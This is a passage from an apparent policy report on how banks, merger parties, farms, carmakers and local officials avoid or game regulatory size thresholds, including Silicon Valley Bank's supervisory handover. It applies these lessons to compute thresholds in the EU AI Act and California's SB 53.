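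In March 2024, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. It leaned towards daily averages because these would remove the incentive to reduce activity in December, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2024). In a joint reply with two other associations, the GFMA, a trade body for large financial firms, referred to "perceived" window dressing. The Basel Committee's November 2025 assessment still used year-end values, taken from 2024. US regulators have their own surcharge for the eight American G-SIBs and included changes to it in a March 2026 package. *G-Sib capital surcharge*, from the trade publication Risk.net, discusses averaging as one of these changes.

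A developer could not do the same with training compute, because compute is a running total that does not fall. But if an AI law counted users or employees on a fixed date, a developer near the threshold could delay a product launch or a round of hiring until the day after.

### Harmful activity below the line

In the cases so far, firms changed themselves or their figures, but a threshold can also redirect the activity the rule was meant to control. *Supranational supervision* compares European banks that had lent to the same company. Banks under the ECB had to set aside more capital for the loan than banks under a local supervisor, and the tighter supervision of larger banks led particularly risky activity to shift elsewhere. A risky borrower has a reason to prefer a bank that has to set aside less capital for the loan.

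American merger law provides a sharper test because Congress changed its size threshold. Until the 1970s, rival firms sometimes merged quietly, hoping their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 ended these "midnight mergers" by making firms notify the antitrust agencies and wait before merging, but it exempted small deals. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* describes how an amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum from $15 million to $50 million and dropped a second trigger based on the percentage of shares a buyer acquired. A $40 million purchase of a competitor could still be illegal after the change, but the firms no longer had to notify the agencies in advance.

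Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that antitrust investigations of the deals newly exempted by the amendment fell to almost zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply, and Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to firms' response to the lighter scrutiny. This reaction is much stronger than the pile-up at $75 million of float, perhaps because it required so little of firms. They only had to go ahead with deals that the prospect of review had previously discouraged, without borrowing, shrinking or holding down their share price.

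Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that a rise in such mergers does not show that competition suffered. This was a fair criticism of the 2019 evidence, since rivals may merge for good reasons, and a deal between two small firms in a large market may hurt nobody. Later research did find harm in one industry, American dialysis clinics. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, mergers exempt from notice almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse, while the agencies policed reported mergers effectively. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought about $2 billion in benefits.

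Dialysis may be an extreme case, because patients need treatment several times a week and cannot travel far for it. An acquisition too cheap to report can therefore remove the only competitor within reach, so a deal's price is a poor proxy for that harm. Yet the reporting threshold has kept rising, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) notes that the vast majority of US mergers and acquisitions now go through without antitrust review. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model trained with little compute that is very good at one dangerous task. Its developer would stay below a compute threshold without trimming a training run or adjusting any figures.

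## Silicon Valley Bank's passage between supervisory tiers

Some banks slow their growth as they near a size threshold, but Silicon Valley Bank kept growing and crossed one. It failed on 10 March 2023, before several of the upper tier's main duties applied to it.

The bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors, and put much of the money into long-dated bonds. About 94 per cent of its deposits by value had no federal insurance. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began to draw down their cash. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion for the day after. California's bank regulator then closed the bank.

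The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had been Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor. The *Executive Summary* of the Fed's April 2023 review blames the bank's managers first, but also finds that supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses and were slow to make it fix those they found. The Fed's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, then carried out its own inquiry. Its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives a fuller account of how one team of supervisors handed the bank to another.

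### The tiers after 2018

The Dodd-Frank Act originally required stricter rules, called "enhanced prudential standards", for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards cover capital, risk management and liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out cash quickly. They also include stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide what to require of groups between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed's "tailoring rule" of October 2019 sorted large banks into four categories by size and by risk indicators such as cross-border business. Silicon Valley Bank would enter Category IV, the category with the lightest rules, at $100 billion in assets.

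The Fed also divides banks into groups for supervision. Its regional group covers banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, and a large-bank group covers most banks above that. In July 2018, the Fed raised the line between the two from $50 billion to $100 billion to match the new law. A bank that reached $100 billion therefore got new rules and new supervisors at about the same time. One official told the Federal Reserve OIG that supervision below that line had become more "small bank like", with a $95 billion bank treated much like a $10 billion one.

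### From $50 billion to $212 billion

| Date | Assets | Event |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | About $50bn | Supervisors and the bank start to discuss its move to the large-bank group |
| End of 2018 | $57bn | The new $100bn line has kept it in the regional group |
| End of 2019 | $71bn | The Fed has adopted the tailoring rule |
| End of 2020 | $116bn | The bank has passed $100bn |
| June 2021 | $161bn | Its four-quarter average passes $100bn, which puts it in Category IV |
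| November 2021 | | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity |
| End of 2021 | $209bn | The new supervisory team is still incomplete |
| May 2022 | | Three urgent findings criticise the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | $211bn | Supervisors complete the new team and downgrade the bank for the first time since 2017 |
| November 2022 | | Supervisors find its interest-rate model unreliable |
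| March 2023 | $212bn | The bank fails with 31 findings still open |
| 2024 | | Its first supervisory stress test would have taken place |

The year-end figures for 2018 to 2020 come from PortfolioSavvy, which compiles company filings. Those figures and the last one are for the parent group, which was slightly larger than the bank.

The two inquiries disagree on when the bank changed supervisory groups. The Federal Reserve says February 2021, and the Inspector General says June. Between those dates, the regional team was finishing its annual ratings while the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank locally, recruited a new team.

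### Delays written into the rules

Raising the threshold for large-bank supervision had the largest effect. The Federal Reserve estimated that the change delayed such supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The higher threshold also removed the bank's reason to prepare, and management made no plan at that stage for meeting the stricter standards.

Averaging delayed Silicon Valley Bank's entry into Category IV by another six months. A bank entered that tier only when its assets averaged at least $100 billion over four quarters, a rule that prevents one unusual quarter from changing a bank's tier. But the average lags far behind when assets rise quickly, and Silicon Valley Bank had $161 billion by the time it qualified.

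Silicon Valley Bank then had a phase-in period between entering the tier and having to meet its requirements. According to the Federal Reserve, a bank that crossed the threshold by 30 September became subject to the stress-test rules on 1 January of the second calendar year afterwards, which for Silicon Valley Bank was 2023. The Fed tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so the first test would have been in 2024. Any extra capital required as a result would have been due on 1 October 2024, almost 19 months after the bank failed. Under the earlier rules, the first test would have been in 2020.

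This timetable was not unusual. Charles Schwab, a brokerage group that owns a bank, reached the $100 billion category in 2019 and had its first test in 2022, according to Fortune (2023). Annual testing would not have been enough to save Silicon Valley Bank either, because a 2023 test on the same calendar would have produced results in June, three months after the bank failed.

Some duties did take effect before the bank failed. From July 2022 the bank had to run its own liquidity stress tests, and it repeatedly failed them. Management arranged some extra funding, but too slowly, and switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. The shortfall broke a Fed regulation, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of it as "operational" and did not order an immediate fix.

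### Delays in the handover

No bank had moved from the regional group to the large-bank group since the Dodd-Frank standards began, and the Fed had no written procedure for such a move. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more staff in March 2021. Officials in Washington approved six in May and six in June, and the team's leader started recruiting that summer. The Federal Reserve OIG found that the team was not complete until August 2022, 14 months after the formal move.

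Meanwhile, as the bank grew, the old team had been spending less time on it, with 7,919 hours in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020. The Fed planned examinations using a model originally built for banks with less than $10 billion, which recommended only 50 hours a year on liquidity. In 2020 the Fed also cancelled five examinations, because the pandemic threatened hotels and restaurants more than technology firms. In 2022 the new team spent 24,719 hours, more than three and a half times the 2020 figure. Fed staff called the change a "cliff effect".

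By the end of 2020, it was clear that the bank would soon change tiers, and it had already hired a consultant to help it prepare. But senior officials did not want supervisors to appear to apply large-bank standards early. The Federal Reserve OIG accepts that supervisors could not have enforced those standards before they took effect, but argues that large-bank examiners could still have joined the regional team's examinations and judged how ready the bank was.

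In May 2021, the regional examiners rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity strong. By that autumn, the team that replaced them had found basic weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity and was considering downgrades. The new team put off its ratings by six months, partly because it thought it needed more evidence to overturn such recent ones.

Regional examiners relied heavily on financial results, which were excellent during the technology boom, while large-bank examiners concentrated on governance and risk-management processes. The bank therefore passed to a team that paid less attention to its finances shortly before they deteriorated. In late 2022 the Fed trained its community and regional examiners to assess banks when interest rates were rising, but the Inspector General found no similar training for the large-bank group.

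### Reluctance to escalate

When it failed, the bank had about three times as many open findings as similar banks. Most of these would sit near the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, because supervisors required the bank to fix a problem but did not penalise it. Supervisors twice planned a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action one step higher. They dropped the first, on information technology, in 2021. They worked on the second for more than seven months, and it was still a draft when the bank failed.

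Supervisors were also slow to act on interest-rate risk. Examiners noticed weaknesses in 2020 and 2021 but raised them only as advice. In June 2022 the Fed's surveillance staff listed the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses, meaning losses on bonds they had not yet sold. The supervisory team scheduled a full review of the bank's interest-rate risk for May 2023.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this record in *Bank Supervision* (2024). GAO found that supervisors had identified many concerns since 2018 without taking formal enforcement action, and that the Fed's procedures for escalating a concern were often unclear. A later GAO report adds that the Fed had no enforceable rules on corporate governance and risk management, which may also have delayed stronger action.

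Accounts differ on why supervisors hesitated. In interviews for the Federal Reserve's review, staff described pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the Inspector General does not blame a less assertive culture, and blames the 2018 and 2019 changes only for weaker supervision in the range from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

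Older bank failures suggest that the problem began earlier. The Federal Reserve cites an Inspector General's study of 35 banks, most of them small, that failed between 2009 and 2011. Many examiners had spotted the main risks but acted too late to reverse the decline. Supervisors can therefore hesitate even when a bank stays in the same tier, though in this case the handover gave them another reason to wait.

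### Whether stricter rules would have caught the problem

The Congressional Research Service (2023) sets out an argument against blaming the higher threshold. It holds that the bank's main problems were interest-rate risk, liquidity and a narrow customer base, which the standards that apply to every bank were more likely to catch than the special rules for large ones. The record largely supports this, because supervisors already knew about all three problems and had the power to act.

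An earlier stress test might even have been reassuring. The Fed's scenarios nearly always assumed a recession with falling interest rates, and CU Times (2023) lists only 2013 and 2015 as exceptions. Mises Wire, published by a free-market institute, reports that the severe scenario for 2022 put the ten-year government bond yield at 0.7 per cent. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have gained value in that scenario. The 2023 scenario also assumed falling rates. The Fed had a variant with high rates but, according to *The AOCI elephant in the DFAST room*, used it only to estimate trading losses at the eight largest banks.

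The old capital rules would have helped a little. They would have made the bank deduct from its capital the losses on bonds it was willing to sell, which would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent at the end of 2022. That was still above the 7 per cent it needed to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. Neither set of rules counted its far larger losses of $15.2 billion on bonds it meant to hold until they matured, which nearly equalled its equity of $15.5 billion.

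The old liquidity rules are better evidence for the stricter regime. They required enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis, and the Federal Reserve calculates that the bank would have been about $14 billion short in February 2023. Correcting that shortfall earlier would have forced managers to face the problem. Still, $14 billion is a third of what customers withdrew on 9 March. The Fed also concedes in its review that the bank might have kept its foreign business small enough to escape the requirement, and that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as quoted by the ABA Banking Journal. The delays in the handover and in escalation are harder to excuse, because supervisors did not need new rules or a stress test to avoid them.

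### Changes to thresholds since the failure

In its review, the Fed raised the idea of a "portfolio entrance exam" for fast-growing banks about to change supervisory groups. In response to the Inspector General, it promised to issue written guidance on these transitions by the end of 2024. The guidance would cover how soon to form a bank's new supervisory team.

In 2026 the debate turned to raising the thresholds. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in June that the thresholds would change soon, and banks hoped regulators would tie them to economic growth (Bautzer, 2026, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*). Walker (2026, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*) listed American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business among the main beneficiaries. By September the Fed was drafting higher thresholds, according to Holloway (2026,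 *Fed weighs raising bank oversight thresholds, Reuters reports*). That month, Williams (2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*) described a Senate bill to index them. By December the Fed was considering adjusting the dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

Indexing a threshold keeps ordinary growth in the economy from pushing banks into a higher tier, but it makes little difference to a bank growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did. If a $100 billion threshold rose by 5 per cent a year, it would reach about $128 billion after five years. The bank grew from $116 billion to $142 billion in the first three months of 2021, so the indexed threshold would have delayed its move to the higher tier by about a quarter. A $250 billion threshold would have left it in the lower tier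 until it failed.

The Fed is also reorganising supervision into five regions, each under one leader, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, October 2026). If some banks change supervisors as a result, the reorganisation will also create handovers.

### Growth during the phase-in

Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in late 2020, and the results of its first supervisory stress test would have come out in mid-2024, three and a half years later. For a bank growing at an annual rate *g*, the ratio of its size at the first results to the threshold is

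(1 + *g*)<sup>3.5</sup>.

A bank growing at 10 per cent a year would have reached 1.4 times the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, growing about 73 per cent a year, and at that pace it would have reached 6.8 times the threshold. Its growth stalled in 2022, but by then it was already twice the size at which the upper tier began.

If a regulator wants the first results before a bank is more than 25 per cent above the line, a bank growing at 10 per cent a year could be allowed about two years and four months to produce them. Silicon Valley Bank, at its fastest growth, could have been allowed only five months, and an AI developer might have to be allowed less, since AI capability grows faster than any bank's assets. The Fed took 14 months to finish staffing the new team, so a shorter phase-in would have worked only if the Fed had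 started hiring before the bank crossed the line.

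## How farms, factories and carmakers respond to environmental thresholds

The Federal Reserve misjudged Silicon Valley Bank's condition, but it could read the bank's size from its accounts. Environmental regulators often have less information and must judge the harm from a barn or a chimney by a proxy, such as the number of animals, or by readings from a local official. A firm that wants lighter duties can stay small, as some banks do, but sometimes it can change the proxy or the reading instead.

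### Hog farms that open just below the limit

Manure from large livestock farms can pollute rivers, and in 2003 the US government tightened its Clean Water Act rules for them. The stricter rules applied to hog farms with at least 2,500 animals. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) tested whether farms adjusted their size to avoid these rules. According to The Pig Site's *Strict Rules Limit Farm Size* (2012), the researchers used farm censuses from before and after the change (2002 and 2007) and focused on farms that only fatten pigs for slaughter.

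Before the new rules, the number of farms changed smoothly with size around 2,500, but by 2007 there was a sharp break at that threshold. An estimated 8 per cent of potentially covered farms near the threshold had avoided the rules by staying just below it, and in some states the share was as high as 23 per cent.

Most of this avoidance came from new farms that opened just below the threshold, and much less from existing farms that cut their herds, probably because barns are expensive. A farmer who has already built for 3,000 pigs loses money by leaving stalls empty, but one who is still drawing up plans can build for 2,400. A regulator that looked only for shrinking farms would have missed most of the avoidance. An AI developer can similarly plan its next training run to stay just below a threshold.

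Compliance costs also seem to have slowed growth. In an earlier conference paper, Sneeringer and Key (2010) found that farms in states where compliance cost more grew 23 per cent less than comparable farms elsewhere, after allowing for earlier trends in each state. Regulated farms in those states were also 5.8 per cent more likely to close.

Whether avoidance harmed rivers depends on how much the rules cut pollution at the farms they covered. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025) linked the regulatory records of Iowa farms to pollution monitors downstream, and found that the 2003 rules lowered ammonia below large hog farms by 6 to 8 percentage points. If the rules cut pollution per hog by 7 per cent, then in Kaplow's comparison of total harm, a farm that keeps 2,499 hogs to stay outside the rules does more damage than it would have done with 2,600 hogs under them, but less than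 it would have done with 3,000. The break-even point is about 2,690 hogs. It would be higher if the rules cut pollution at the farm by more than the river readings suggest, which is plausible because rivers also carry ammonia from other sources.

### Small changes to a car's fuel rating

Some thresholds apply to products. R&D World gives the example of a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon, which can be taxed much more than one rated at 22.5, though it uses only about 2.4 more gallons of fuel over 12,000 miles.

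In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied two American policies that use thresholds. The Gas Guzzler Tax, created in 1978, penalises cars with low fuel economy, and a separate rule requires fuel economy labels on new cars. They found that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for the better treatment. Their 2010 draft reports the same behaviour across policies in the United States and Canada, where a 2007 programme combined taxes on inefficient cars with rebates for efficient ones.

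A carmaker can raise a car's rating by re-engineering it slightly, and the car then burns less fuel. But a notch directs this effort poorly, because it gives the maker a strong reason to improve a car that is a tenth of a mile per gallon short of a line and almost none to improve one in the middle of a bracket, even if the same money would save more fuel there.

Carmakers can land very close to a threshold because they control the design and can test it before sales begin. Companies avoiding the $75 million disclosure threshold left a margin because they could not control their share price. Developers control training compute much as carmakers control fuel ratings, so a developer avoiding a compute threshold would not need to leave much of a margin.

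### Heavier cars for an easier target

Japan's fuel economy rules set each car's target according to its weight, and the target fell in steps as weight rose. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, call this attribute-based regulation because compliance depends on a secondary attribute, here weight, that the government was not trying to control.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that cars under 1,200 kilograms must travel 17 kilometres on a litre of fuel, while cars of 1,200 kilograms or more must travel only 15. A car that weighs 1,190 kilograms and travels 16 fails. Its maker can redesign the engine, or add 10 kilograms and pass, even though the extra weight makes the car burn slightly more fuel.

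Japanese carmakers made cars heavier in response to the rules, as Ito and Sallee confirm in their published article. In an earlier draft, they estimated that 10 per cent of vehicles in Japan bunched at the weight notches. They put the harm to other people from the added weight at $1,500 for each affected car sold, or $700 million a year across the market, which implies about 470,000 affected cars a year. The dollar figures come from the draft and depend on how one values the harm from a heavier car.

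The government later began to offer an incentive for cars that beat their target by a large enough margin. Ito and Sallee used this change as another test, comparing cars sold in 2008 with cars sold in 2012 and following individual models through their redesigns. A carmaker could earn the incentive by making a model more efficient, heavier, or both.

The government had a reason to tie the target to weight, since a single target for every car would have been easy for the smallest and close to impossible for the largest. Ito and Sallee count potential benefits of this approach as well as costs. Replacing the steps with a slope would have removed the large reward for adding the last few kilograms needed to reach the next step. But every extra kilogram would still have loosened the target a little, so to remove the distortion completely, the government would have had to stop basing the target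 on weight.

The carmakers made their vehicles more harmful to qualify for lighter treatment, because the attribute that earned it was itself harmful. None of the hog farms made its pigs more polluting to fall under the limit. An AI rule could have the same flaw as the carmakers' rule if it eased a developer's duties for a feature that makes a model harder to supervise.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

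Even a good measure of harm can mislead if the polluter knows when the regulator will take it. Under the Clean Air Act, some American air monitors run only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air quality in the monitored areas on days when these monitors were on and days when they were off.

The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Zou attributes the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, which were largest in high-pollution periods, when a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing or mining.

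The monitors in this case worked properly, and the air was cleaner on the days they sampled it, but those days were wrongly treated as typical. If a city's pollution stood at 12 units on five days out of six and 9 on the monitored day, the official average would be 9 and the true average 11.5. Year-end window dressing by large banks works the same way, and the remedy for both is to measure more often or on unpredictable days. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the EPA's Inspector General has examined this "pollution gap" and describes monitoring sites that run only every third, sixth or twelfth day.

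A local agency can also turn the monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors stopped sampling on days when the county had issued a pollution alert. Alerts rest on the local government's own forecasts, so an official who wanted to avoid a bad reading would know when to expect one. They first examined a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, whose shutdown during a 2013 traffic jam was suspected to be deliberate, and found that its sampling rate was 33 per cent lower on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Bad conditions can also cause equipment to fail, so the pattern alone does not prove intent at any one site.

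### False readings in Chinese cities

From 2000, China published a daily air pollution index for its major cities. Chen, Jin and colleagues explain in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* that a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day". From 2003, the requirements for a national model city award included blue skies on at least 80 per cent of days. The government raised the share to 85 per cent in 2007, which meant 311 days in an ordinary year instead of 292. The index also counted in the evaluation of local governments, so a reading just above 100 could hurt an official much more than one just below it.

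Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined the daily pollution concentrations that cities reported from 2001 to 2010. About half of the cities reported doubtful figures for PM10 (fine airborne particles), with a break at the cut-off, which suggests that someone had changed either the pollution levels or the figures. The suspicious reports tended to come on days when an anomaly would have been hardest to detect, which points towards altered figures, because there would be no reason to hide a real improvement.

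Cities might still have produced the jump in the reported figures by shutting factories for a day to get under 100. Greenstone, He and colleagues had better evidence, because the Chinese government later installed automatic monitors whose readings bypassed local officials. Their study covers 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, with the exact date each station switched. Recorded pollution rose when the automatic monitors took over, while satellite data showed no change in actual air quality, so the earlier readings had been too low. Under-reporting was more likely in heavily polluted cities and less likely in richer ones.

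The false readings also hurt people who relied on them. After automation, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20 per cent, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves too little. Bad data about a dangerous AI model could mislead its users as well as its regulator.

In both countries, satellite data let researchers distinguish changes in polluters' behaviour from changes in the readings, which they could not have done with the official figures alone. In the United States, the air itself varied with the monitoring schedule, so polluters had changed what they did, though only for a day. In China, the official figures changed while the air stayed the same.

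Automation did not end the tampering. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for, among other things, stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. Two months later, the country's top court and prosecutor made such tampering a crime. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities that gave other contracts to the outside firms operating their monitors. Pollution fell noticeably around the time a city signed such a contract with its firm. After a reform, the practice became more common among officials young enough to win promotion, but not among those aged 58 and over. Inspectors may not stay independent if those they inspect can offer them other work, and AI developers could offer a great deal of work to the firms that audit them.

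### "Once in, always in"

A firm in the upper tier may try to leave it. A keep-in rule prevents this by holding the firm to the upper tier's duties even after it drops below the threshold. The United States applied such a rule for more than twenty years to factories that emit hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and toxic metals.

The Clean Air Act calls a plant a "major source" if it has the potential to emit 10 tons a year of any one hazardous air pollutant, or 25 tons of any combination. Smaller plants are "area sources". Major sources must meet standards based on the best-controlled plants in their industry, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*. These controls often cut a plant's emissions below the major-source threshold. In May 1995 the EPA issued guidance that such a plant would remain a major source permanently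 once its first compliance date had passed. The consultancy ALL4 describes the aim as preventing "backsliding".

| Date | What happened | Could a plant leave the upper tier by cutting emissions? |
|---|---|---|
| May 1995 | EPA issues the guidance | Only before its first compliance date |
| January 2007 | EPA proposes to replace it but never finishes | As before |
| January 2018 | EPA withdraws it | Yes, at any time |
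| November 2020 | EPA publishes a formal rule to the same effect | Yes, at any time |
| September 2024 | EPA partly reverses the 2020 rule | Yes, but plants under the standards for seven long-lasting pollutants must keep meeting them |
| June 2025 | A resolution of Congress cancels the 2024 rule | Yes, at any time |
| January 2026 | EPA restores the 2020 text | Yes, at any time |

The last step was a formality because the 2024 rule had lost all legal force when President Trump signed the resolution (Federal Register, 2026). Congress used a procedure that also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without a new law. Court challenges to the 2020 rule by environmental groups and several states were still undecided at the end of 2025.

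Supporters of the original policy worry that plants may pollute more if they can become area sources. Suppose a plant would emit 60 tons of a pollutant a year without controls, and emits 4 tons with them. As an area source, it could run the controls less often or switch to cheaper ones, letting its emissions more than double while staying just under the 10-ton threshold. *House Votes to Undo Industrial Air Pollution Protections*, a campaigners' statement on the 2025 resolution, calls this a loophole.

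Opponents of "once in, always in" argue first from the statute. In its 2020 rule, *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112*, the EPA concluded that the Act's definitions contain nothing that fixes a plant's status at a particular date. Opponents also object to the policy's incentives. A plant that emitted 12 tons with its controls running, and could get down to 9 by changing a solvent, would have paid for the solvent and kept every duty. In the May 2025 House debate (Congressional Record, 2025), a supporter of the resolution complained that the policy restricted even plants that had invested heavily.

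Under the 1995 guidance, a plant could still avoid the upper tier altogether by getting below the threshold before its first compliance date, which gave plants a reason to cut emissions early. The guidance also made entry to the tier permanent. In the notch model, this is the same as raising the cost of crossing the threshold, so more plants should have stopped just short of it. Nobody seems to have measured how many did.

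After the policy ended, the EPA examined the permits of 69 plants that had moved to the lower tier since January 2018. The permits of 68 still required the methods the plants had used to meet the stricter standards. The remaining plant had dropped those methods and might emit more. The agency then looked at 72 industry categories and found that emissions could rise in seven. About 3.1 per cent of the plants it could analyse might pollute more if they changed tiers and their permits let them turn down adjustable controls. It also expected some plants to cut emissions to qualify for the lower tier, as opponents of the policy had argued.

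Small percentage increases can still add up to many tons. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA's own analysis implied that emissions would rise by 919 to 1,258 tons a year, roughly what 90 to 125 plants would emit at the 10-ton limit. That range is a projection, while the count of 69 is based on permits that regulators had already written. But the permits set requirements and don't measure actual emissions. The EPA was also defending its own rule, and the first plants to move may have been those with the least to gain from weaker controls.

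If the 68 permits are typical, they weaken the case against a narrower keep-in rule, which would let plants leave the upper tier only if they kept their pollution controls. The EPA valued the savings from reclassification at $90.6 million a year and attributed them to lighter administrative duties, which a plant can have while still running its filters. The narrower rule would therefore have cost most plants little, and would have stopped the one that did not keep its controls. The agency proposed something close to this in *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2023), which would have required each departing plant to accept federally enforceable limits against increases in emissions. The final rule of 2024 covered only seven pollutants, and Congress later overturned it.

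Why a plant falls below a regulatory threshold matters more than whether it does. A factory that has stopped using a toxic solvent no longer poses the danger that solvent created, but one that relies on a filter becomes dangerous again if somebody turns the filter off. A keep-in rule, which continues to regulate a plant after it drops below the threshold, makes much more sense for the second factory, and for an AI model that passes its tests only because of removable safeguards.

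The 2020 rule is usefully strict with plants that rise above the threshold again. They must meet the major-source standards immediately, without a phase-in like the one Silicon Valley Bank had. They also remain liable for violations from before they changed tiers.

### Measurements that the regulated party does not control

Most of the avoidance in finance involved a firm's size, or its size on a particular date. The environmental cases add two problems that matter at least as much for AI. Carmakers changed the proxy in a way that caused harm of its own, and officials changed the measurement while the pollution continued. Lowering a threshold would not have helped with either problem. A second source of data that local officials could not influence exposed the false readings, and regulators still lack such a source for training compute.

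## Which AI models the legal thresholds catch and miss

The European Union and California both use compute figures reported by developers to decide which AI models need the closest oversight, but regulators have no independent check on those figures. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model can count as a systemic risk under EU law without being covered by California's frontier law.

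### Four laws

The three state laws all require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), written shortly before the governor signed the law.

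| Law | What brings a model or developer in | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk; the Commission can also designate a model below that | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties if the developer also has over $500m in yearly revenue | Basic report on each new frontier model and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk assessments |
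| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, along the lines of California's law | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, along the lines of the other two state laws | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports, yearly independent audit |

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on similar bills in the other two states. The Carnegie Endowment credits California's law with inspiring both of the others, so its wording matters outside California too.

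The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it.

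The Commission can designate a model for the upper tier if the threshold misses it, but only if somebody notices the model and the Commission has enough evidence to act. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model outside the upper tier normally still has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, which it says might happen because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can get more capability from the same 10²⁵ FLOP. But as more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, ordinary developers cross 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a reason to raise it.

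California has a slower procedure. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust the definition. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendation to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030.

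### What California's two tests cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

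SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained a model above its compute threshold, whatever their revenue. A company with sales of $50 billion whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train has no obligations under the law. Above the threshold, a developer's obligations depend on its revenue. A start-up with sales of $50 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to write a safety framework, publish its assessments of catastrophic risk or send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

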